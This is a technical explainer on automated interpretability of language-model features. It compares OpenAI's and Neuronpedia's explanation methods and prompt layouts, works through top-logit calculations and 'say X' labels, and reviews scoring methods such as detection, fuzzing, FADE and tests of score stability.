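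Strong examples alone don't show where a unit fails to activate, so OpenAI's method includes a revision step. GPT-4 suggests possible counterexamples to its own explanation, the subject model runs on them, and GPT-4 revises the explanation based on the activations. For example, if the explanation is "the word 'New' in place names", GPT-4 might suggest sentences about New Jersey and New Orleans. If the unit doesn't activate on them, the explanation has to become narrower.

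Revision raised the scores, but it also adds several model calls for every unit, which requires a lot of computation when there are hundreds of thousands of units. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extends revision to neurons with several meanings. It breaks a neuron's activations down into separate components of meaning, clusters these, and uses the activations to revise the explanations over several rounds. The resulting explanations correlate better with the real activations than those from single-pass methods.

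Bills and colleagues also tried changing the unit instead of the explanation. They took a random direction in layer 10 and treated activation along it as a neuron's activation. GPT-4 explained the direction and simulated its activations in the usual way. With the simulated activations held fixed, their correlation with the real ones is a smooth function of the direction, so the researchers could use calculus to turn the direction slightly and raise the score. They then got a new explanation for the adjusted direction and repeated the process.

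The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, while neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. According to Atkinson and Feucht, 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the search optimised only the directions for the score. Still, it shows that layer 10 contains directions that GPT-4 could describe far better than it could describe the typical neuron. It doesn't show that the model uses those directions, or that a set of them would account for most of what the layer does. Sparse autoencoders, which came into wide use soon afterwards, look for a whole set of directions at once, without using explanations.

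### Does the layout matter?

Lee and colleagues objected that presenting a text as a column of tokens and numbers takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself and is hard for a person to follow. In October 2023 they compared this layout with four simpler ones, using OpenAI's code and the same worked examples.

The simplest alternative, called Summary, gives the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most active tokens. For the "New York" excerpt, it would show the five words as ordinary text and then "New". A second layout, Highlight, puts square brackets around the active tokens in the excerpt. A third combines the brackets with the list, and a fourth adds the activation values.

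| Layout | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 as explainer | Score, GPT-4 as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pair list | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Brackets, list and values | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 |

The scores are averages over random neurons, 960 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer and 480 with GPT-4, and the simulator was always GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. Every alternative layout scored higher than the pair list when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, but with GPT-4 the layouts' scores differed by less than their margins of error.

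The pair list could lead to a poor explanation, as it did for one neuron in layer 36. Given the pair list, GPT-3.5 described the neuron as responding to "words related to financial markets and economic conditions". Given the Summary layout, it wrote "prepositions, specifically the preposition 'to'". Human raters gave the first description an average of 1.4 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the second 4.8. GPT-3.5 seems to have picked up the subject of the excerpts from the pair list but missed which token had the high activations.

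Human ratings of a larger sample followed the same pattern. Five of the researchers rated explanations of 48 neurons without knowing which layout had produced them. With GPT-3.5, Summary averaged 4.31 and the pair list 3.49. With GPT-4, the averages were 4.40 and 4.37, too close to show which layout was better.

The fourth layout drops the zeros but keeps every nonzero value that matters, and with GPT-3.5 it did better than the pair list. Summary has no values and did better still. So the weaker explainer probably had trouble reading the table and got little use from the exact activations. For a stronger explainer, the main reason to use a simpler layout is to save tokens, since Summary needs less than half as many.

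EleutherAI uses a similar layout for features. Its prompt shows each excerpt as ordinary text with double angle brackets around the active tokens, as in "he was <<over the moon>> to find". Researchers can set a threshold so that only tokens above some fraction of the excerpt's highest activation get brackets. This threshold can change what the explainer concludes. Without one, the invented excerpt would read "a flight <<to New York>>", which looks like a feature for a destination. With a threshold of 30%, it would read "a flight to <<New>> York", which is closer to the truth.

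EleutherAI also tried listing the activation values after each excerpt. This and other additions did not significantly improve its scores, which fits what Lee and colleagues found.

### The method since 2023

Papers still used the pair list in 2025. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends it to models that take both images and text, and some of its prompts pair the token list with an image altered to show where the neuron is active. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) uses it for simulation and has the simulator write out the activations as whole numbers from 0 to 10. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats the 2023 protocol almost unchanged, including the five excerpts for GPT-4 and the simulation by GPT-3.5.

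Three papers from 2026 mark activations within the text instead of putting every token on its own line, though so few papers don't amount to a survey. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, gives the explainer excerpts marked with double angle brackets. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses triple ones. Unlike OpenAI's prompt, its instructions state that an activation can depend only on the marked token and the tokens before it. This should make the explainer less likely to conclude that a feature fires on "New" because "York" follows. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) puts the activation in brackets within the running text when it asks a model to choose the better of two descriptions.

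Neuronpedia's version of the method, *oai_token-act-pair*, keeps the list of token-activation pairs and uses OpenAI's default prompts. Its page credits the method to OpenAI and lists new explainer models and context windows (the amount of text a model can accept at once) as Johnny Lin's additions. The explainers on the page include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

Different explainer models can give completely different explanations of the same feature, so a feature's label on Neuronpedia depends partly on which model wrote it. Using the same method on one feature in Gemma 2B, GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations", GPT-4-turbo gave a longer description of place names, and GPT-4o-mini wrote "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations".

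Many of the labels also begin with padding such as "terms and phrases related to". In May 2025 Neuronpedia added a variant, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, which keeps the list of token-activation pairs, also shows the explainer the feature's top logits, and asks it to leave out such phrases. Its labels can be as short as "Legal citations" and "Although", but some are just "code" or "unclear".

A month later, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced *np_max-act-logits* and called *oai_token-act-pair* Neuronpedia's previous primary method. Lin's main criticism was that explainers using the older method focus on the token where the feature peaks, so they usually miss features that predict the next token, such as the "New York" feature.

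## How does the logit-based max-activation method work?

Neuronpedia wrote *np_max-act-logits* for attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led a model to predict a particular next token, with arrows showing how features influence one another. Such a graph often has hundreds of features even after a program has removed the least influential ones, so each feature needs a label that people can read at a glance, without an opening like "terms and phrases related to".

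Neuronpedia describes the method as an attempt to replicate the automatic labels in Anthropic's attribution-graph paper. But *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers labelled the features in their graphs by hand. They sometimes started from an automatic label, but generally found human labels more reliable. For the more abstract features, they looked at the texts on which the feature fires, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and the other features it connects to. Neuronpedia's explainer gets only the texts and the promoted tokens, and its labels are similarly terse.

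### Computing the top logits

Each feature has an output direction $d$, which is its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. When the feature has activation $a$, it contributes $a \cdot d$ to the residual stream. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row $u_v$ for each vocabulary token $v$, and multiplying it by $d$ gives one number per token:

$$\ell = W_U\, d, \qquad \ell_v = u_v \cdot d$$

The top logits are the ten tokens with the largest $\ell_v$. Calculating them requires only the model's weights and the feature's direction, whereas finding the top-activating examples means running the model on millions of tokens of text.

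Suppose, unrealistically, that the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, and that the invented "New York" feature has $d = (0.2, 0.1)$:

| Token | Its row of $W_U$ | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| York | (3, 1) | 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Jersey | (1, 2) | 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 | 0.4 |
| banana | (−2, 1) | −2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 | −0.3 |

The feature's activation is 7.5 on the word "New" in "a flight to New York", so it adds 7.5 × 0.7 = 5.25 to the logit of "York" and 3.0 to the logit of "Jersey". Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the odds of "York" against "Jersey" rise by a factor of $e^{2.25}$, or about 9.5, if nothing else changes. The activation on "to" is 0.75, so the additions there are a tenth as large. The activation scales every addition equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, so a feature has the same list of top logits for any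 text.

Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, looked at these numbers for features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For most features, the values for the whole vocabulary form a rough bell curve with some outliers, and the top outliers are often related words. One feature's top tokens, for example, were about statistics. A list of the top ten tokens can be informative because the outliers usually show what the feature represents.

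The same calculation works for ordinary neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron that raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are presumably years. EleutherAI showed such tokens to an explainer before Neuronpedia did. In a 2024 prompt, it had the explainer list the tokens that a feature boosts before writing its explanation.

### What the top logits leave out

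The calculation follows only one route from the feature to the output. Later layers also read what the feature has added to the residual stream and respond to it, and their responses change the logits too. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, separate these indirect effects from the direct one. Suppose only two blocks come after the feature, and let the matrices $J_1$ and $J_2$ describe how each block's output responds to a small change in its input. If the activation rises slightly, the logits change at the rate

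$$W_U (I + J_2)(I + J_1)\, d = W_U d + W_U J_1 d + W_U J_2 d + W_U J_2 J_1 d$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and represents the part of the stream that passes through a block unchanged. The top logits come from $W_U d$ alone. The next two terms are the effects through the first and second blocks separately, and the last is the effect through both in turn. Each further block doubles the number of terms.

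A feature in an early layer has many blocks after it, so its direct effect may be a small part of what it does. Consistent with this, *Query Lens* reports that many features, especially in early layers, have top logits with no recognisable theme. Ameisen and colleagues also find that promoted tokens are more meaningful in later layers. At release, Neuronpedia ran its method on the Gemma 2 2B transcoders for layers 16 to 25, the model's last ten layers.

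Normalisation is a smaller problem. Before the model multiplies the residual stream by $W_U$, it divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, so how much a feature adds to a logit depends on everything else in the stream. The figure of 5.25 does not include this effect.

A feature's effect depends on context because later layers can use the feature differently in different texts. Attention can also carry its contribution to later positions, where it may affect a word several tokens ahead. A fixed list of tokens for the next position shows neither effect.

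The explainer also receives only the tokens at the top of the list. Bloom and Lin describe a feature whose top logits suggest that it promotes tokens with a space and two capital letters, as in an abbreviation, but over the whole vocabulary it appears to promote all kinds of tokens in capitals. Another feature promotes tokens that don't begin with a space. These tokens have little else in common, so ten of them would look like a random sample.

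Some units mainly lower logits. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* studied neurons that recur in separately trained GPT-2 models. It found that those promoting particular tokens become more common after the middle of the network, but that neurons suppressing particular tokens become much more common near the very end. One such neuron lowers the logits of tokens containing an open parenthesis. *np_max-act-logits* gives the explainer only positive logits, which are probably the least informative ones for a unit like this.

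### Four lists instead of one column

OpenAI's explainer gets a long column of tokens with a number beside each. The explainer in *np_max-act-logits* gets four lists, which for the "New York" feature might look like this:

| List | Contents | The "New York" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Peak tokens | the token with the highest activation in each example | New, New, New, ... |
| Tokens after the peak | the token that comes right after each peak | York, York, York, ... |
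| Top positive logits | the ten tokens the feature promotes most | York, Jersey, Manhattan, ... |
| Excerpts | about 24 tokens of text around each peak | "a flight to New York", "the mayor of New York", ... |

The first two lists match position by position. Neuronpedia's page for a feature in Gemma 3 27B shows the lists that the explainer received from a closely related method. The peak tokens include "something", "locked" and "DIAG", and the second list contains "has", "must" and "state" in the same positions. An explainer can rejoin the pairs as "something has", "locked must" and "DIAG state".

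Both lists on that page have ten entries, so the explainer probably saw ten examples. The ten aren't always distinct. For a feature that fires on the titles of famous works, two of the ten peaks on Neuronpedia are "Everywhere" in the film title *Everything Everywhere All at Once*.

None of the lists contains activation values. For the "New York" feature, this removes the low activations on "to" and "York". The omission probably matters little for most features, since Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues found no clear benefit from exact values when they compared prompt layouts in 2023. But the values also show how many tokens in an excerpt activate the feature. If a feature fires on every word inside quotation marks, OpenAI's column would have high numbers on all of those words. The new format would give ten peak tokens with nothing in common, and the explainer would have to notice the quotation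 marks in the excerpts.

Explainers seem to look for a pattern first in the peak tokens, then in the tokens after them, then in the logits, and last in the excerpts. For example, OpenAI's o3 wrote a label on the method's page that begins "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS" and ends with "photo captions". The prefix apparently means that o3 found the pattern at the third step. Checking in this order is reasonable because the peak tokens can give a specific answer immediately, such as when they are all forms of the word "thought", while the excerpts contain many words unrelated to the feature.

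### From "New" to "say York"

The token-activation-pair format draws the explainer's attention to "New", which has the highest number. In the four-list format, "York" fills a list of its own. According to Lin, the explainer is prompted to look for a pattern in that list and, if it finds one, to answer with "say" followed by the pattern. For the invented feature, the answer would be "say York".

The explainer could still answer "New". All ten peak tokens are "New", which is as clear a pattern as ten copies of "York", and they come first. An explainer that stops at the first pattern will give much the same label as before. "Say" labels should be more dependable for a feature whose peak tokens differ but the tokens after them match. The method's page lists 20 recent labels, and none has the "say" form. However, nine of them are for features in layer 12 or earlier, where one would expect fewer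 features of this kind.

The "say X" form comes from Anthropic's hand-made labels. Ameisen and colleagues use it for output features, which promote a specific token or group of related tokens and are common in late layers. In one of their examples, a model has to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after reading the "N". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features for saying each first letter in the right place, and these lead to a feature labelled "say DAG". The label "DAG" would not show whether the model had read the acronym or was about to write it.

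That distinction matters when reading an attribution graph as a series of steps. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it may first activate features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". Patel, Zhang and Hu use a language model to sort such features into groups in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026). Their prompts tell it not to group a feature that represents a concept with one that promotes the concept's name.

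A "say" label is a claim about the model's output, and the evidence for it can be weak. The tokens after the peaks show what came next in the corpus, which is not always what the feature promotes. Suppose a feature fires on the word "Los" but does nothing to predict the next word. "Angeles" would still fill most of the list of following tokens, because it often follows "Los" in English text, and the explainer might write "say Angeles". The top logits are a partial check, since the feature directly raises the score of "Angeles" if that token is among them.

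The check fails in one of Lin's examples. Every token after the feature's peaks was "8", so the explainer wrote "say 8", but the top logits were unrelated to the number. The feature may promote "8" through later layers, which the top logits don't capture. Or it may just fire where an "8" happens to follow. One could test this by amplifying the feature and measuring whether "8" becomes more likely.

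Patel and colleagues use their own, stricter prompt for features of Gemma 2 2B. It tells the explainer to treat the activating texts as its main evidence and to use output tokens only when they form a clear and consistent pattern. If the peak tokens are content words, the label should normally name the concept. If they are words that set up what follows, such as prepositions or articles, the label can begin with "say", but only if the same thing keeps appearing after them. The explainer must omit "say" when the evidence is unclear. The prompt also lists the tokens that the feature suppresses most, which Neuronpedia's method does not.

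The "New York" feature is a borderline case under this test. "New" looks more like a content word than a preposition, which favours the label "New York", but "York" always follows it, which favours "say York".

### Short labels

Lin explains that chat models tend to pad labels because developers train them to answer in full sentences. For example, an explainer that finds the word "story" at every peak tends to write "tokens related to the word 'story'". The prompt for *np_max-act-logits* therefore includes an instruction to be concise, a list of padding phrases to avoid, and examples of good short answers. The code also cleans up the reply before Neuronpedia stores it, but this doesn't always work, as the "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS" label shows.

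A label of one or two words is quick to read but can be ambiguous. "Many" could mean that the feature fires on the word "many" or that it responds to large quantities. Short labels also make disagreements between explainers harder to interpret. For a layer-0 feature of Gemma 2 2B that fires on "non-consecutively", Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con", a string of letters, and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech", a subject area. Neither label is long enough to include an explanation.

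Short labels also make different features look alike. Neuronpedia's page for *np_max-act*, a simpler version of the method, shows three features from layers 19, 23 and 27 of Llama 3.1 8B that all have the label "cute". They may respond to the same word but have different effects, or one may respond to cuteness in general. Patel and colleagues let their explainer write a longer label, of up to five words, and add a phrase or two of detail where necessary.

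Lin also concedes that the explainer may miss subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, because it often works from lists of tokens and is prompted to be brief. He had not found an example by June 2025. A hypothetical example is a feature that fires on "New" only if an airline's name appeared 40 tokens earlier. A 24-token window would leave out the airline, while OpenAI's 64-token excerpts would have a better chance of including it.

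### Neuronpedia's four methods

Neuronpedia has four methods that differ in the evidence they give the explainer and in how closely they direct it.

| Method | Evidence | Instructions | Features on its page |
|---|---|---|---|
| *np_token-act-pair-logits* | token-activation pairs and top logits | OpenAI's prompt, with a request for brevity | Gemma 2 2B transcoder, layer 16 |
| *np_max-act-logits* | the four lists | detailed, with examples | mostly Gemma 2 2B, also GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B |
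| *np_max-act* | peak tokens and excerpts | require a concise answer | mostly Llama 3.1 8B, also Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 |
| *np_acts-logits-general* | the four lists | fewer instructions and examples | Gemma 3 27B transcoder, layer 5 |

Neuronpedia's May 2025 variant, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, was an intermediate version that added the top logits but did not list the tokens after each peak separately. The labels on its page come from layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the ten layers that *np_max-act-logits* covered a month later.

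*np_max-act* leaves out the logits, which makes sense for early layers. Neuronpedia used both *np_max-act* and *np_max-act-logits* on a collection of Gemma 2 2B features named "CLT", the usual abbreviation for cross-layer transcoder, which is a transcoder whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. Neuronpedia got the explanation "Explaining" for a layer 20 feature using *np_max-act-logits*, and "explains" for a layer 0 feature using *np_max-act*. These two pages are consistent with Neuronpedia choosing the method by layer, but they are too few to establish that it does so across the whole collection.

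The two labels are nearly identical, but the features promote different words. The top logits of the layer-20 feature include "express", "explain", "tell" and "describe", so it seems to help the model produce words about explaining. The layer-0 feature lowers the logits of "explains" and "Explains" the most and raises those of "what", "how" and "that", so it seems to respond to the word "explains" and promote words that often follow it. *np_max-act* gave the explainer no logits, so the layer-0 label describes only what the feature responds to. With the logits, the explainer might have written "say what or how", which would describe only what the feature promotes.

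Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* relies on the explainer's judgment. Its page recommends models at least as capable as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, wrote all 20 labels listed there, which describe features of Gemma 3 27B.

"Neuronpedia's explanations" can therefore mean the output of any of these methods or of OpenAI's. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares its own descriptions with Neuronpedia's. It assumes that Neuronpedia's follow Bills and colleagues but notes that the exact procedure isn't documented in detail. Many feature pages, including the two for "Explaining" and "explains", now name the method and the explainer under the label. Researchers who use the labels as a baseline should report both.

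### Labels that contain the explainer's reasoning

One of the 20 labels on the page for *np_acts-logits-general* is hundreds of words long, for the feature with the peak tokens "something", "locked" and "DIAG". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite copied out the lists, went through the pairs, and tried and rejected several descriptions. Neuronpedia stored all of this text as the explanation. The text breaks off at "Let's reconsider" without giving a final answer, so a better clean-up step could not have recovered one.

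Sometimes the answer comes at the end of a long discussion. On another Neuronpedia page, the discussion of a feature that fires on "thought" ends with "thought process". The discussion of famous titles also ends with an answer, "famous titles and their continuation". For these two features, a program could have kept only the last line. Neuronpedia's feature pages for Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 contain similar text, so the problem is not limited to Gemma 3.

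The stored reasoning also shows the rules the explainer was trying to follow. The explanation should have 3 to 20 words, but it may be a single word. It should be specific and describe a pattern without listing tokens. It must not begin with "This neuron detects" or contain phrases such as "words related to". The length rule seems to have caused trouble. In its reasoning about a feature that fires on "fact", also stored by Neuronpedia, the explainer counts the words in one candidate after another and rejects some as too short. This text also breaks off, in the middle of a check against the rules.

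Long replies stored as labels can mislead both people and programs. The explainer's reply for the "locked" feature includes a passing mention of an Arabic greeting in one of the excerpts, so someone searching the labels for "greeting" might get this feature. A program that groups features by their labels would have to use a page of rejected ideas to group this one.

In all four of the longest examples, the top logits also gave the explainer little help. For "locked", they are mostly fragments in Arabic and other scripts, along with "is" and "tais". For "thought", they include "amperage" and "AnyCPU", a setting in programming tools. The explainer called the list for "fact" too diverse to use. For the famous titles, it could connect only "of", and it based its answer on the peaks and the tokens after them. Four pages are too few to show how often this happens, and the explainers whose reasoning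 is visible may have had unusually difficult features. But the "locked" feature is in layer 5, where *Query Lens* suggests that the top logits would be a meaningless mix. On such a feature, the explainer has to recognise that one of its four lists is noise, and a weaker explainer may find a theme in it anyway.

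## How are explanations scored, and how stable are the scores?

Simulation scoring requires a predicted activation for every token. Most later tests treat an explanation as a classifier, a rule that sorts texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. A classifier can make two kinds of mistake, so we need two numbers to describe how well it works.

### Too broad or too narrow

Precision is the share of texts fitting the explanation that activate the feature. Recall is the share of activating texts that fit the explanation. One of EleutherAI's examples is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, so its precision is low, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, so its recall is low.

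Suppose 100 out of 10,000 excerpts contain "stop". It follows "don't" in 20 of them, "won't" in 10, and something else in the other 70.

| Explanation | Excerpts that fit | Of these, activating | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 100 | 30 | 30% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 20 | 20 | 100% | 67% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 30 | 30 | 100% | 100% |

Simulation scoring seldom penalises the broad explanation. In a top-and-random test with five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones, there is a 97% chance that no irrelevant "stop" appears, in which case the broad explanation can get a perfect score.

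If each excerpt has 64 tokens, and real and predicted activations are always either 0 or 10, even one "bus stop" would lower the broad explanation's score only from 1 to 0.91. The narrow explanation would score only 0.77 if two of the five strong excerpts contained "won't stop". To score well, an explainer should therefore err on the broad side.

### What the judge gets and returns

In most of the newer tests, a language model acts as a judge. The tests differ in what the judge receives and what it returns. They also differ in whether they check the claim about what activates the feature (the input claim) or the claim about what the feature makes the model write (the output claim).

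| Test | The judge gets the explanation and... | The judge returns | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | a list of tokens | an activation for each token | input |
| Detection | excerpts with nothing marked | yes or no: does this excerpt activate the feature? | input |
| Fuzzing | excerpts with some tokens marked | yes or no: are these the right tokens? | input |
| Clarity | nothing else | new texts that fit the explanation | input |
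| Responsiveness and purity | existing texts | a rating of how well each text fits | input |
| Faithfulness | texts the subject model wrote while researchers changed the feature's activation | a rating of how well each text fits | output |

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues show the judge 100 activating excerpts, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 random non-activating ones. The judge sees them five at a time, in random order. Including weak activations makes the test harder than it would be with only the strongest excerpts.

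For fuzzing, the excerpts have double angle brackets around some tokens. With the invented "New York" feature, "a flight to <<New>> York" would be a correct example and "a <<flight>> to New York" an incorrect one.

The usual score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of correct examples accepted} + \text{share of incorrect examples rejected})$$

In detection, the "correct" examples are the activating excerpts. Guessing gives an average score of 0.5. For features of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues' explanations had a median score of 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, compared with 0.51 on both for randomly assigned explanations.

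Detection doesn't test whether the explanation picks out the right token. "References to New York" should score as well as "'New' where 'York' is likely to come next", because they fit nearly the same excerpts. Fuzzing could distinguish them only if an incorrect example had brackets around "York", which rarely happens when a program places the brackets at random.

An explanation can get very different scores on fuzzing and detection. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "is" in sentences like "This is needed because...". Its explanation, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise a bracketed "is" as a linking verb, but so many sentences contain linking verbs that the explanation didn't help it identify the excerpts that activate the feature.

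Another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Telling a web address from other text is easy, while predicting which parts of the address activate the feature is hard.

Over 800 explanations, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation, while detection had 0.44. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 explanations against excerpts. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Simulation therefore has no clear advantage in accuracy to justify its price. These are the estimated costs of scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each:

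| Test | Llama 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole excerpt at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Detection includes non-activating excerpts, but explanations that are too broad can still score highly. In the "stop" example, a perfect judge using "the word 'stop'" would accept all 30 activating excerpts and wrongly accept 70 of the 9,970 others. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.996 because those 70 mistakes are less than 1% of the non-activating excerpts, even though the explanation's precision is only 30%.

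Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random excerpts are a weak test of precision, and a weaker one for rarer features. They suggest instead using excerpts that activate features with similar output directions but don't activate the feature being explained. For the "stop" feature, these might include "bus stop" and "stop sign". They cite earlier work in which many explanations failed to distinguish a feature from similar ones.

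### Scoring without reading the explanation

A high score is good evidence for an explanation only if a scorer couldn't get it while ignoring the explanation. Chen checked this on 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small.

Neuronpedia cuts each activating excerpt to 17 tokens with the peak activation in the middle, so the ninth token is nearly always marked. In the non-activating excerpts, a program chooses which tokens to mark, and it almost never chooses the ninth. Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

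The 0.979 score is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts fell at random, the rule would score 0.880. But a second rule, which counts the marked tokens and ignores their positions, scored 0.969.

OpenAI's simulation data lists each neuron's strongest excerpts first, so an excerpt's position is a clue to how active the neuron is. On 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, predicting activity throughout the first five excerpts gave a correlation of 0.227 with actual activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, which used the explanations.

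The judges don't seem to have exploited the position of the marks. Each judge saw only 16 examples where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the judges rarely made the same mistake. Chen also cut new excerpts at random points, so that the peak could fall anywhere. On these, one commercial model had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it must have been using the explanations. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best score a rule can get on the same data without the explanation.

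### Clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness

Puri and colleagues designed the four FADE measures to show what is wrong with an explanation as well as how wrong it is.

For clarity, the judge writes new texts from the explanation alone. If $a_c$ is the unit's activation on one of these and $a_n$ its activation on an ordinary text, clarity is

$$\left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

where $P$ is the share of all possible pairs in which the written text has the higher activation. If this share is 80%, clarity is 0.6.

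A low clarity score can show that an explanation is too broad even when its other scores are high. For example, one feature in Puri and colleagues' study fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with two wins under her belt", but its description is just "belt". A judge asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because existing texts that activate the feature contain the word.

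But the clarity score depends on which texts the judge happens to write. EleutherAI points out that a judge given the explanation "the word 'stop'" might write only sentences with "don't stop" and so miss that the explanation is too broad.

Responsiveness and purity use existing texts. The judge rates 500 of them, 50 from the most strongly activating and 450 with weaker activations. It gives a 0 if the concept is absent, a 1 if it is partly present and a 2 if it is clearly present. FADE discards the texts rated 1 and computes responsiveness by applying the clarity formula to the texts rated 2 and the texts rated 0.

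Purity is calculated from a ranking of the same texts by activation, highest first. For each text rated 2, the calculation takes the share of texts rated 2 among that text and those ranked above it. Purity is the average of these shares. For example, if only the first and third texts are rated 2, purity is the average of 1 and 2/3, or 0.83.

Purity is what statisticians call average precision. It treats the feature's activation as the prediction and the concept as the truth, while EleutherAI reverses these roles. Low purity means that many strongly activating texts don't fit the explanation, which EleutherAI would call low recall. Clarity is closer to what EleutherAI calls precision.

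Purity can be low even when the simulation score is high. An explanation for a unit in Llama 3.1 8B lists names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna" and has a simulation score of 0.77. These names do activate the unit, but purity is close to zero because the word "is" in certain contexts and some patterns in code also activate it.

Faithfulness is the only FADE measure that tests the output claim. The subject model continues 50 texts while a program multiplies the unit's activation by factors from −50 to 50, or for a feature, sets it to those multiples of its highest recorded activation. The judge then rates the continuations. If $R_0$ is the share that express the concept when the activation is zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any factor, the score is

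$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If the share rises from 10% to 28%, faithfulness is 0.18/0.9, or 0.2. To save computation, Puri and colleagues ran this test only when clarity and responsiveness were both at least 0.5. This can exclude from the test explanations that correctly describe a feature's output but not its input, such as "words about reputation" for the Gemma feature that promotes such words. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring, which also tests claims about output, doesn't have this requirement.

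Puri and colleagues estimate that evaluating a thousand features costs about $24 in GPU time and $4 in calls to GPT-4o mini. They describe their setup as inefficient, so the GPU cost could probably be reduced.

### Testing the same features again

Researchers often use these scores to compare types of sparse autoencoder or to select the features that are easiest to explain. Both uses assume that a feature would get much the same score if someone repeated the test with slightly different choices. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) checked this by repeatedly scoring features of Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model.

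They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and changed one thing at a time:

| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code |
| Draw | five random samples of ten excerpts, taken from each feature's top 100 |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini |
| Wording | the original explanation and three paraphrases |

Gemini Flash was the judge throughout. The draw experiment had somewhat fewer features than planned, 239 for Pythia and 159 for Apertus.

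Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. If one feature scores 0.8 every time and another scores 0.4 every time, the intraclass correlation is 1. It is about 0 if each feature's scores vary so much that an earlier score doesn't help predict the next one, and estimates can be slightly negative. Van der Ben and colleagues consider anything below 0.5 poor and anything from 0.75 up good.

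In this table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

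Rewording an explanation makes little difference to simulation and detection scores, and detection scores also remain stable when a different model writes the explanation. The choice of excerpts affects scores far more. For simulation, a feature's score on one draw of excerpts does not predict its score on the next.

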